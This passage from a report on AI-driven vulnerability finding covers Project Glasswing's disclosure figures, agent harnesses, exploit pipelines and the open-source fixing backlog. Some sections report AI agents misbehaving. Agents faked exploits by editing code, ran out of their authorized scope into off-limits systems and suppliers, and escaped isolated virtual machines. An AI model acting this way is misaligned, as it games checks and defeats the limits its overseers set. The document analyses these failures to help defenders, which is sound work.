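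The exploitation results are based on even less data. In the main sample, attackers exploited 59 flaws in Glasswing firms' products within three months of disclosure, and only 8 in Chinese products. Evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products, but on the same day for Glasswing firms' products.

The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a better match, and disclosures rose only about 40 percent relative to them, with weaker statistical support. Part of the difference is timing, since this check covers only April and May, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Some firms in the comparison group also gained access. Anthropic lists Cloudflare as a partner that was already using the model by May, and Okta was among the organizations admitted in June, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations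 in 15 countries*. Monthly disclosures by Oracle, also in the comparison group, rose from 28 before the launch to about 720 between June and September, more than any Glasswing firm's.

Disclosures record only some of the flaws a company found, and the number of flaws still in its software is unknown. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes. The study therefore covers conversion only until a maker ships a fix, and it cannot show how many machines became safer.

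### What the companies say they found

The companies' own figures are much larger than the public record, and outsiders have not checked them. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures of all severities a month at the 13 firms. Some of the gap exists because companies usually wait for a fix before they publish.

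Some of these flaws will never become public. Cloudflare told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare disclosed no CVEs in April and May, probably because a company that runs its software itself can fix it without telling customers to install anything.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave a more informative comparison. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison still depends on how much Mozilla spent on each search, which Anthropic does not report.

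In October, Anthropic raised the total for partners to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the public CVE catalog, shows about 30,000 CVEs from all software makers over the same four months. Partners may well have found 129,000 real flaws, but the two totals cannot be counts of the same kind of thing.

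Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to work out how much of the rise the model caused. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 major software organizations and found that the count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 2,500 in July, five times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

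Epoch AI was nevertheless unsure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and the same money spent on older models might have found many of the same flaws. When the model searched curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI was more confident about the model's skill with exploits, which it estimated to be about seven months ahead of the trend. An exploit also confirms that a flaw is real, which saves work for the people who check the model's reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to validate the models' output, as well as direct them.

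By autumn the rise had spread far beyond the original members. In Epoch AI's dataset, serious CVEs from all sources rose from about 2,900 in March to about 8,500 in October. Nobody can separate the effects of early access from those of publicly available models using those totals alone.

### What a program would have to publish

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November 9, two of them known to have been exploited. That count leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and credited to their own staff. To judge the effect on member companies, a government or foundation would need the following from those companies or from the AI company.

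- The date each organization gained access, so that analysts do not put members in the comparison group.
- Findings by month after removal of duplicates, with who verified them and who rated their severity, including flaws in services that never get a CVE.
- Computing cost and staff hours, and the same figures for a search of similar code with an older model. Without these, a better model looks the same as a bigger budget.
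- The dates on which the company found each flaw and shipped the fix, and the share of users who had installed it after 30 and 90 days.
- How often someone outside the company independently found the same flaw within a year. Frequent overlap would suggest that attackers could have found these flaws too.
- For every zero-day that attackers used in a member's product, whether the company had scanned the code beforehand and what the model reported.

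The last two items come closest to measuring attacks prevented, and a member can collect them without outside data. Companies will hesitate to list flaws they have not yet fixed, but Anthropic already deals with this in its open-source work. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a public ledger that holds a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the report that does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the code. Withdrawn findings stay on record, and the November update lowered three totals from the month before.

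An AI company could also make the comparison fairer when it has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once. It could admit some of them in random order and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. The wait would need to last only a few months, and applicants already wait when a company reviews applications in batches.

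## Using AI agents and developer subsidies to find and repair flaws

An organization that gets early access to a strong model still has to work out how to fix flaws with it. A model asked to find flaws in a large program reads only a small part of the code, loses earlier findings as its working memory fills up, and tends to report flaws even when there are none. R&D World, summarizing the internet company Cloudflare's experience, reported that a single session covers a fraction of 1 percent of a hundred-thousand-line program.

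Companies that get better results divide the work among many agents. An agent is a model that can run programs and choose its next step based on the results. Ordinary software around the agents, called a harness, gives each one a small job and stores what it finds. AI developers now sell such systems and subsidize them for some defenders.

### From code to tested patch

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an eight-stage system that finds and checks flaws in 128 of the company's code repositories. A separate system, which runs on a different model, then decides which flaws matter and writes the fixes.

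For example, Cloudflare mentions a memory-safety error in a loop of about thirty lines that processes an incoming message. The loop reads from the stack, the program's scratch memory, when it should read the message. Cloudflare describes only how an agent demonstrated the flaw, so the rest of this example illustrates how the system would treat it.

1. Recon: Three agents map the code and write a threat model, which sets out who might attack the program and how. They start from about ten standard types of attack and can invent others to suit the repository. Here they would note that strangers can send the program messages.
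2. Hunt: Many agents each look for one type of attack in one part of the code. Before an agent can report a flaw, it must state who the attacker is and what protection the flaw defeats. In the example, a stranger's message makes the program read memory it should not touch. The agent copies the loop into a small test program, runs it with memory checks on, and shows that the data came from the stack. It also has to propose a patch.
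3. Validate: Ordinary code checks that the files named in the report exist. Another agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the report. It might look for an earlier check that already rejects malformed messages.
4. Gapfill: The system orders more searches wherever the hunters covered a part of the code thinly.
5. Dedup: Code and agents merge reports with the same cause. One hunter might have reported the loop as a crash and another as a leak of data.
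6. Trace: An agent checks which other repositories use the loop and whether an outsider's message can reach it there. If so, the system starts new hunts in those repositories.
7. Feedback: The system rewrites the instructions for later searches, using the failures so far.
8. Report: A script writes up the result for people to read.

The second system compares the finding with those already recorded, then judges whether an attacker could reach the loop in the software as Cloudflare runs it. Another agent adapts the patch to the project's style and runs the demonstration as a test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A person reviews every patch before it is merged.

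This process eliminates most candidate flaws. By June 2026 the discovery system had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another search tool raised the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. It does not report how many of those they have fixed.

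Cloudflare gives typical times for one repository of about 30,000 lines. Its system finds about 80 distinct flaws and proposes patches for them in roughly 14 hours. The ten or so most urgent fixes reach live systems in 5 days, and the others follow over 15 to 20 days. Repair takes much longer than the search, even at a company that owns the code and runs it on its own machines.

An organization can start small. Cloudflare began with a single file of instructions, about 450 lines long, which it has published. The company recommends adding a database and the first three stages, then building the others only when their absence causes problems. One run isn't enough, because in Cloudflare's experience it finds about half the flaws that several runs find and tends to miss the subtler ones. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale with Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws found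 with earlier models when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more of high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and what came after

The best earlier reference point is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Seven of the 42 entrants ran their systems for about 143 hours on real open-source projects written in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

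The organizers planted 63 flaws in the scored projects. They wrote most of them by hand, based on old flaws, so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. A patch earned up to 6 points and an input that triggered a flaw up to 2, because a patch saves a developer more work. The penalty for wrong answers was small. A system that was right half the time on a project lost about 6 percent of its points there, whereas a real maintainer who received one false report for every true one would soon stop reading the reports.

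DARPA announced that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, or 77 percent, and patched 43, or 61 percent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Those percentages correspond to about 70 planted flaws, more than Zhang and colleagues count, so the exact shares depend on which projects one includes. The $152 is not a cost per flaw, because eight of the scored challenges had no planted flaw.

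The contest produced less of lasting use than its organizers had hoped. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that finalists had to publish their systems as open source and could get help bringing them to market. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems largely unusable outside the original teams, because each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer exists. After they adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found 10 new bugs in 8 projects, 3 of them high-severity. A government that funds a contest like this should also budget to maintain the resulting systems.

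Since then, agents have come to rely less on older tools. All seven finalists used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail, and two relied on it alone to find flaws. Cloudflare later gave its bug-hunting agents a conventional code scanner, but in a month of runs they never used it, and instead read the code and ran pieces of it.

Agents are also now working at a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a pipeline of agents on the Linux kernel, using a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents narrowed their search to the 7 percent of the code that matters most for security and that ordinary users can reach. They found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. Other agents then built working exploits for 948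 distinct flaws, each of which would let an ordinary user take over the machine, and wrote a patch for each flaw.

The run cost $1.21 million in credits, or $1,279 per flaw. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so each new one cost about $2,060. Neither figure includes the cost of the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch. Both are still low compared with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single exploit of this type.

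The repair figures are less impressive. Kernel developers had patched 61 of the flaws when the ten-day search and manual analysis ended, and by early November OpenAI had sent them 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The Vanguard USA relayed a claim that developers had patched everything, which doesn't fit those numbers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* described OpenAI's post as partly like marketing for the new model but did not dismiss the results.

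### The tools on sale

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own agents for finding and repairing flaws. The figures in the table come from the companies and measure different things.

| Tool | What it does | What the company reports | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | Searches for unknown flaws | 20 flaws in a first batch (August 2025) | Flaws reported to software makers |
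| Google's CodeMender | Writes patches and rewrites risky code | 72 fixes in six months (October 2025) | Fixes contributed to open-source projects |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | Checks each change to a program and proposes patches | Over 11,000 high-severity and critical flaws in 30 days (March 2026) | Flaws flagged in scanned code |
| Anthropic's Claude Security | Scans a company's code and proposes patches | Over 2,100 flaws in three weeks (May 2026) | Flaws patched |

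In July 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep agent, guided by intelligence about attackers' plans, had found a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about, and that Google had stopped them before they could use it. This is one of the few direct claims of a prevented attack, though outsiders cannot check it. It suggests that searching for flaws is more useful when defenders have some idea of where attackers are looking.

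OpenAI's Codex Security began as Aardvark. It builds a threat model of the whole repository, checks every new change against it, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a patch for a person to approve. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the tool found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but that figure doesn't show how many false alarms it raised. CSO Online's *OpenAI says Codex Security found 11,000 high-impact bugs in a month* (2026) reports that the 11,000 flaws were found across more than a million code changes and that about 800 of them were critical.

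The Claude Security figure is the most useful of the four for judging how well discoveries turn into fixes, because it counts patches at companies that use the software themselves. Anthropic attributes the speed to these customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others the tool had found.

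### False findings and bad patches

Agents produce false findings in ways that a simple test can miss. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code so that their exploit worked, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote a test that proved nothing, such as showing that a function meant to run commands does so. The remedy is to run each demonstration against an untouched copy of the code and have a different model try to refute it. In an early stage of OpenAI's Linux work, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. A test that checked only whether the agent had taken over the machine would have passed all 200.

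Agents also overrate the severity of the flaws they find. Six outside firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4 percent, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. A team that follows the model's ranking will spend time on minor problems before fixing more serious ones.

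The opposite mistake, missing a real flaw, is harder to notice because a failed search can look like one that found no flaws. Cloudflare found that temporary errors from the AI provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so the harness recorded the search as finished with no findings. The company now reruns any search that finds nothing.

A bad patch can hide the symptom and leave the flaw in place. In the parsing example, an agent might add a line that rejects only the exact message used in the demonstration. The test would then fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as Cloudflare requires, but a slightly different message would still make the loop read the wrong memory. The final of DARPA's contest used a better check, testing each patch against the triggering inputs of all seven teams. A company can do something similar by having a second model look for new ways to trigger the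 flaw after the fix. OpenAI told its agents to look for variants of each Linux flaw before finishing a patch.

Patches can also break other features. Cloudflare warns that a model left to patch freely may quietly damage an unrelated feature, and its security chief cautioned against deploying fixes faster than the full set of tests can run. Cloudflare doesn't report how many proposed patches its reviewers reject. A buyer should ask for that number and for the share of fixes that engineers later had to undo. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* recommends testing again after the fix is deployed, since an approved patch may never have reached the machines.

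### Agents that leave their assigned target

The persistence that helps an agent find flaws can also lead it into systems that its user has no right to test. OpenAI tests for this by placing an off-limits service within the agent's reach. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within bounds in 94.49 percent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93 percent. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in every run when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment. Without them, a defender who ran 10,000 such tasks with GPT-6 Cyber would still expect about seven violations.

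Other tests of OpenAI's models are less reassuring. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's result that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI found the reverse in a different simulation, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release Astra attacked software suppliers outside its scope, without being asked to, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. A score of 0 percent on one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when a different shortcut is available.

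Written limits do not always hold either. OpenAI disclosed that in an AISI exercise that began in July 2026, models went out of bounds 19 times, even though the instructions named several systems as off limits. Two of those cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Defenders therefore also need technical barriers, such as test machines with no internet access and no real passwords. Such barriers can also fail. In OpenAI's own controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines, and the company then patched the software involved.

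### Who gets the subsidies

Developers subsidize defenders mostly through credits for using their models. Anthropic offered participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. OpenAI promised $10 million in February 2026, mainly for work on open-source software and critical infrastructure. In September, it committed $1 billion, which it aims to see used within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

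That commitment covers subsidized access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships. Eligible organizations include water and power operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started with the United States and planned to extend the offer to partner countries. OpenAI does not say how much of the $1 billion is credits and how much is people's time.

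Little is public about how much of this support has been used. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing lists what participants found but not how much of the credit they had spent, and OpenAI's six-month figure is a target. OpenAI did describe a smaller case, in which it offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help to US states and water utilities after a series of attacks. Teams used the help to review code and settings, write patches and confirm fixes without interrupting water service, but OpenAI does not say how many utilities took part or how much they used.

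Credits also pay for searching for flaws, which is already cheap. At the price of the Linux run, $1 billion would buy about 800 searches of that size. Cloudflare spends almost all of its computing budget on hunting for flaws, but it says its patch-writing agent is the slowest part of the system, and people still review every patch. Its agents also made more than 25,000 requests for tools or test machines they lacked, and a person often had to supply them. Many water utilities have too few staff to handle such requests, however many credits they have.

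Paying people to help may therefore do more than offering a larger credit. OpenAI has started a pilot that gives public bodies and water systems both access and hands-on help. It runs the pilot with MS-ISAC, a US center that shares threat information among state and local governments. For open-source projects, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes security engineers who check findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes. Most of the engineers come from Trail of Bits, the security firm that finished second in DARPA's contest.

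A government or foundation that co-funds such a program should ask it to report, for each type of recipient, the credits used, the staff hours spent, the number of fixes running on live systems, and the number of fixes confirmed by a later test. Credits alone measure only how much the developer gave, valued at the developer's own prices.

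## Turning findings into fixes in open-source software

Credits and agents help least where staff time is scarcest, which is often in open-source software, code that anyone may read, use and change for free. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can tell an employee to fix it. If it finds one in an open-source library, a component that thousands of programs share, it has to send a report to whoever maintains the library and wait. A fix to such a library can reach all those programs, but getting from the report to the fix is difficult.

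### A few people behind a lot of code

An October 2026 report by The Data Drop found that 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two*. Paul Eggert, who teaches at UCLA, works unpaid to maintain the time-zone file used across Linux systems. Four people maintain SQLite, a database built into Android, Windows and every major browser. The 23 projects are a selection, so the result is not an estimate for open source as a whole, but a great deal of other software depends on them.

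Every report adds to maintainers' work, whether or not it is correct. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine reports and inquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, a member of the project writes that just over 400 reports in twelve months led to 43 published CVEs. The other reports still needed expert review, and sometimes took more of it, because it is often harder to prove that a bug can't be exploited than to prove that it can.

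### Anthropic's scan, stage by stage

The best public record of what happens to AI findings comes from Anthropic, which used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On May 22, 2026, it published the number of findings at each stage.

1. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
2. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.
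3. They confirmed 1,587 as real, and 1,094 as both real and serious.
4. Anthropic disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers. It had another 827 confirmed ones still to report.
5. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

The 530 include some findings outside the 1,587. Some maintainers had asked for everything at once, so Anthropic also sent them findings that nobody had checked, 175 of which the model had rated as serious.

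Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That figure is probably too low, because an average taken so early can include only the flaws that maintainers fixed quickly.

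The November update allows a test of the first reason. The table compares May and November for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
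| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, the 90 days had long passed for all 1,596 reports made by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about three fifths of them would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were probably wrong, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them unchecked, and it has since withdrawn or merged others. Still, the age of the reports no longer explains much of the gap.

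Review is the other bottleneck. By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through them. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the flaws it has confirmed.

### The dispute over the ledger

Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hashed findings described earlier, has become the main evidence for people who think Project Glasswing has failed. On November 9, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed and called the result a "staggering failure." VulnCheck also reported that since September, Anthropic's candidate findings had grown by nearly 12,000, while the ledger had gained only 15 fixes and its duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670.

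As Cornelißen pointed out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended the post with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen has an interest too, since he runs a small AI bug-finding service. He compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found them accurate, but disagreed with VulnCheck's interpretation.

The clearest mismatch is in the number of fixes. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, but the ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". The ledger probably changes a finding's status only when Anthropic publishes the details, which would leave out recent fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted the same mismatch in September, with 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Over the following two months, maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws by Anthropic's count, compared with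 15 by VulnCheck's.

Anthropic's glossary for the ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The jump in duplicates is therefore weak evidence for VulnCheck's reading, which was that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Anthropic admits that it had already reported many of the duplicates to maintainers, so some volunteers presumably had to read about the same bug twice. Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them is better evidence of the delay VulnCheck describes.

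The 94.2 percent of findings that Anthropic calls true positives is a share of the 6,376 that outside firms checked, about 17 percent of the total. It includes real bugs that the maintainer already knew about or does not intend to fix. The total of 37,966 is a poor denominator because it counts every crash or suspicion the model produced.

The ledger also leaves out two things that matter more than its categories: the flaws that Glasswing members found and fixed in their own products, and whether anyone installed the open-source fixes. A survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggests that installation can be slow. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45 percent of the IT service management providers surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

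VulnCheck's main complaint still holds after these corrections. By Anthropic's own figures, about one in eight reported flaws has a known fix after seven months, and Anthropic adds candidates far faster than maintainers close them. VulnCheck's argument that the flaws cannot be very dangerous because attackers have used only two of them is weaker, because a dangerous flaw also goes unexploited if a maintainer fixes it in time.

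### Why maintainers and reviewers disagree

Daniel Stenberg, who started curl and now works on it full time, has been the most prominent skeptic. The first batch of Mythos findings he received contained one low-severity flaw. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he said on November 6 that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 whose status was public, curl had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

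A European review seems to provide contrary evidence. ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, examined 27 software projects with several AI models. According to OpenAI's summary of their November report, maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 potential issues they assessed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results because it supplied some of the models and sells them.

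The results are easier to reconcile once one looks at who judged the findings and what they were asked.

| Findings judged | Judges | Share accepted | What "accepted" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan: 6,376 | Six firms working with Anthropic | 94% | A real bug, even if already known or unlikely to be fixed |
| ENISA and CERT-EU review: 88 | Maintainers | 95% | A genuine issue |
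| Anthropic's reports to curl: 25 decided | curl | 24% | A vulnerability, all of them low severity |
| Reports to OpenSSL from all senders: just over 400 | OpenSSL | About 11% | A published CVE |

A maintainer can agree that a bug is real but decide that it isn't a vulnerability, for example because an attacker could never reach the code. The European figure also excludes issues that maintainers had not yet assessed. And curl is an unusually hard target, since people have audited it for years and have already found most of the easy flaws. The rate for an average project is probably between curl's 24 percent and the firms' 94 percent.

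Disagreements over severity cause more friction than outright errors. Garrity found that, among flaws scored by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A volunteer who stops other work for an "urgent" report and finds a minor bug will be slower to open the next one.

The form of the report also matters. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called AI-generated reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He told Help Net Security (*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026) that a working exploit is the most useful part of a report because an engineer can verify the flaw at once.

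Some projects have changed their rules to cope. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. This saves the team the work of handling them privately but lets attackers see flaws before they are fixed. The project had already ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports, because the money attracted careless and invented ones. Google stopped taking submissions to its own open-source bounty on October 1 and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

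### Firefox and the Linux kernel

Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws, and Mozilla fixed them in a single release. When GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in the autumn, Mozilla again moved quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that it patched all 81, while Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* puts the number at over 60. Even the lower count is about three quarters of the flaws, several times the patch rate in Anthropic's open-source scan.

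Firefox also offers a rare hint that such fixes disable exploits people already have. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into popular software, Mozilla patched a flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that the patch broke their exploits, though teams can withdraw for other reasons.

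The Linux kernel has far more code and many developers whose employers pay them to work on it. OpenAI described its search of the kernel in the post *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) identifies as the original source. As the previous section covered, OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws for about $1.2 million.

OpenAI's researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything, and at the kernel community's suggestion they started with the most serious flaws. The developers received a proposed patch for each flaw, written to match the surrounding code, which is about as much help as the finder of a flaw can give. By early November OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches and planned to send the rest in stages.

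OpenAI's numbers also suggest how often other people find the same flaws. The company counted 588 of the 948 flaws as previously unknown, leaving 360. According to Help Net Security, when the ten-day effort ended, kernel developers had already patched 61 of the flaws, and another 299 were being reported and discussed in public, which also adds up to 360. If these are the same 360 flaws, other people had independently found 38 percent of what OpenAI's agents found, and OpenAI's reports contributed little or nothing to the 61 patches. Attackers searching the same code with a comparable model could expect a similar overlap, which is a strong argument for acting quickly on confirmed findings.

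Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on November 8 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true." The kernel may be catching up, but it has more paid developers than almost any other open-source project.

### What money can buy

Funders can pay for five different things, each of which relieves a different part of the process.

| Purchase | Part of the process it relieves | Example | Sign that it is failing |
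|---|---|---|---|
| More scans | Finding flaws | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Maintainers reject reports or stop answering them |
| Paid triage | Checking reports | OpenAI's Patch the Planet | Confirmed flaws pile up without a fix |
| Ready-made patches | Writing repairs | OpenAI's Linux kernel work | Patches wait for review, or maintainers later undo them |
| Paid maintainers | Everything a project does | Sovereign Tech Agency, Alpha-Omega | Repairs slow down again when the grant ends |
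| Care of abandoned projects | Accepting and releasing repairs | Chainguard's Athena | Users stay on the old version |

Scanning is the easiest step to expand. Anthropic opened OSS Scanner on October 8 as a free service that sends the model's findings to maintainers without human review. To join, maintainers submit a configuration file and a test environment with no internet access. They can also tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. These unreviewed findings have no 90-day disclosure deadline. Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software* reported about 240 sign-ups within about a day.

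In a trial on 48 projects, testers judged 85 of 97 serious findings fit to disclose. Eleven others were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. That accuracy would be welcome, but maintainers still have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only for teams that already keep up with verified reports and have time for more, which excludes most one-person projects.

Paid triage gives the job of checking bug reports to professionals. In Patch the Planet, engineers remove duplicate reports and correct severity ratings, among other checks, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative*. Trail of Bits put its entire research organization on the first 19 projects. By August, it had listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent, and fixes for another 213 were waiting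 for approval. Most of the remaining 1,357, which include reports the engineers had closed as mistaken, had no patch yet.

This is nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's scan, and it was reached in less time, which supports paying people to check findings and write fixes. But the projects were different, and the bugs may have been easier to fix. Cornelißen claims a much higher rate, with 80 percent of 120 findings fixed across 15 projects, and credits his checking before each report. Small, selective efforts usually show better results than large ones, so a funder should expect his rate to fall as the number of projects grows.

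The 213 waiting fixes also show that ready-made patches are not enough, because someone who knows the code still has to decide whether to accept them. ENISA expects checking AI-written patches to become another bottleneck.

Funders can get that judgment by paying maintainers. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder of open-source infrastructure, supports projects including curl, OpenSSL, OpenSSH, Log4j and FFmpeg. It gave PHP, a language that runs much of the web, €205,000 for 2023–2024 and promised €223,680 for 2025–2026, according to UA.News' *Cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold increase in incidents*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe. OpenAI spent roughly five times the 2025–2026 amount on computing for its Linux search alone.

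Such funding has helped in an emergency. In October 2026, cybersecurity agencies warned of serious flaws in the programming language PHP, whose foundation has two full-time employees and 13 contractors. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project supported by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, paid for work that helped identify and fully fix the flaws. Some organizations had to update in a hurry or temporarily shut systems down, but there was no catastrophe. Luck also helped, because some of the flaws proved harder to exploit than expected.

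AI companies' own support comes mostly as computing rather than cash. Anthropic reports $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, and $35 million in Claude credits through its newer Defender Advantage Fund. Credits can fund more findings and draft patches, but volunteers can't use them for living expenses.

Abandoned projects are the worst case because nobody is left to release a patch. Many applications and operating systems read data files with libxml2, whose maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. A funder can pay a new maintainer, pay for a replacement (perhaps in a memory-safe language), or support an organization that maintains its own patched copy.

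Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, started a coalition called Athena that takes the last of these approaches. Two large US banks had told Chainguard that they were finding flaws in open-source packages with frontier models and could not fix them at that scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Athena's members share information about flaws and use an automated system that builds, tests and publishes packages. Users benefit only if they switch to the versions it publishes. Handing a package to a new maintainer carries a different risk. In the xz case of 2024, an attacker spent years earning a maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in a widely used compression library, so anyone paying for a handover should check who is taking over.

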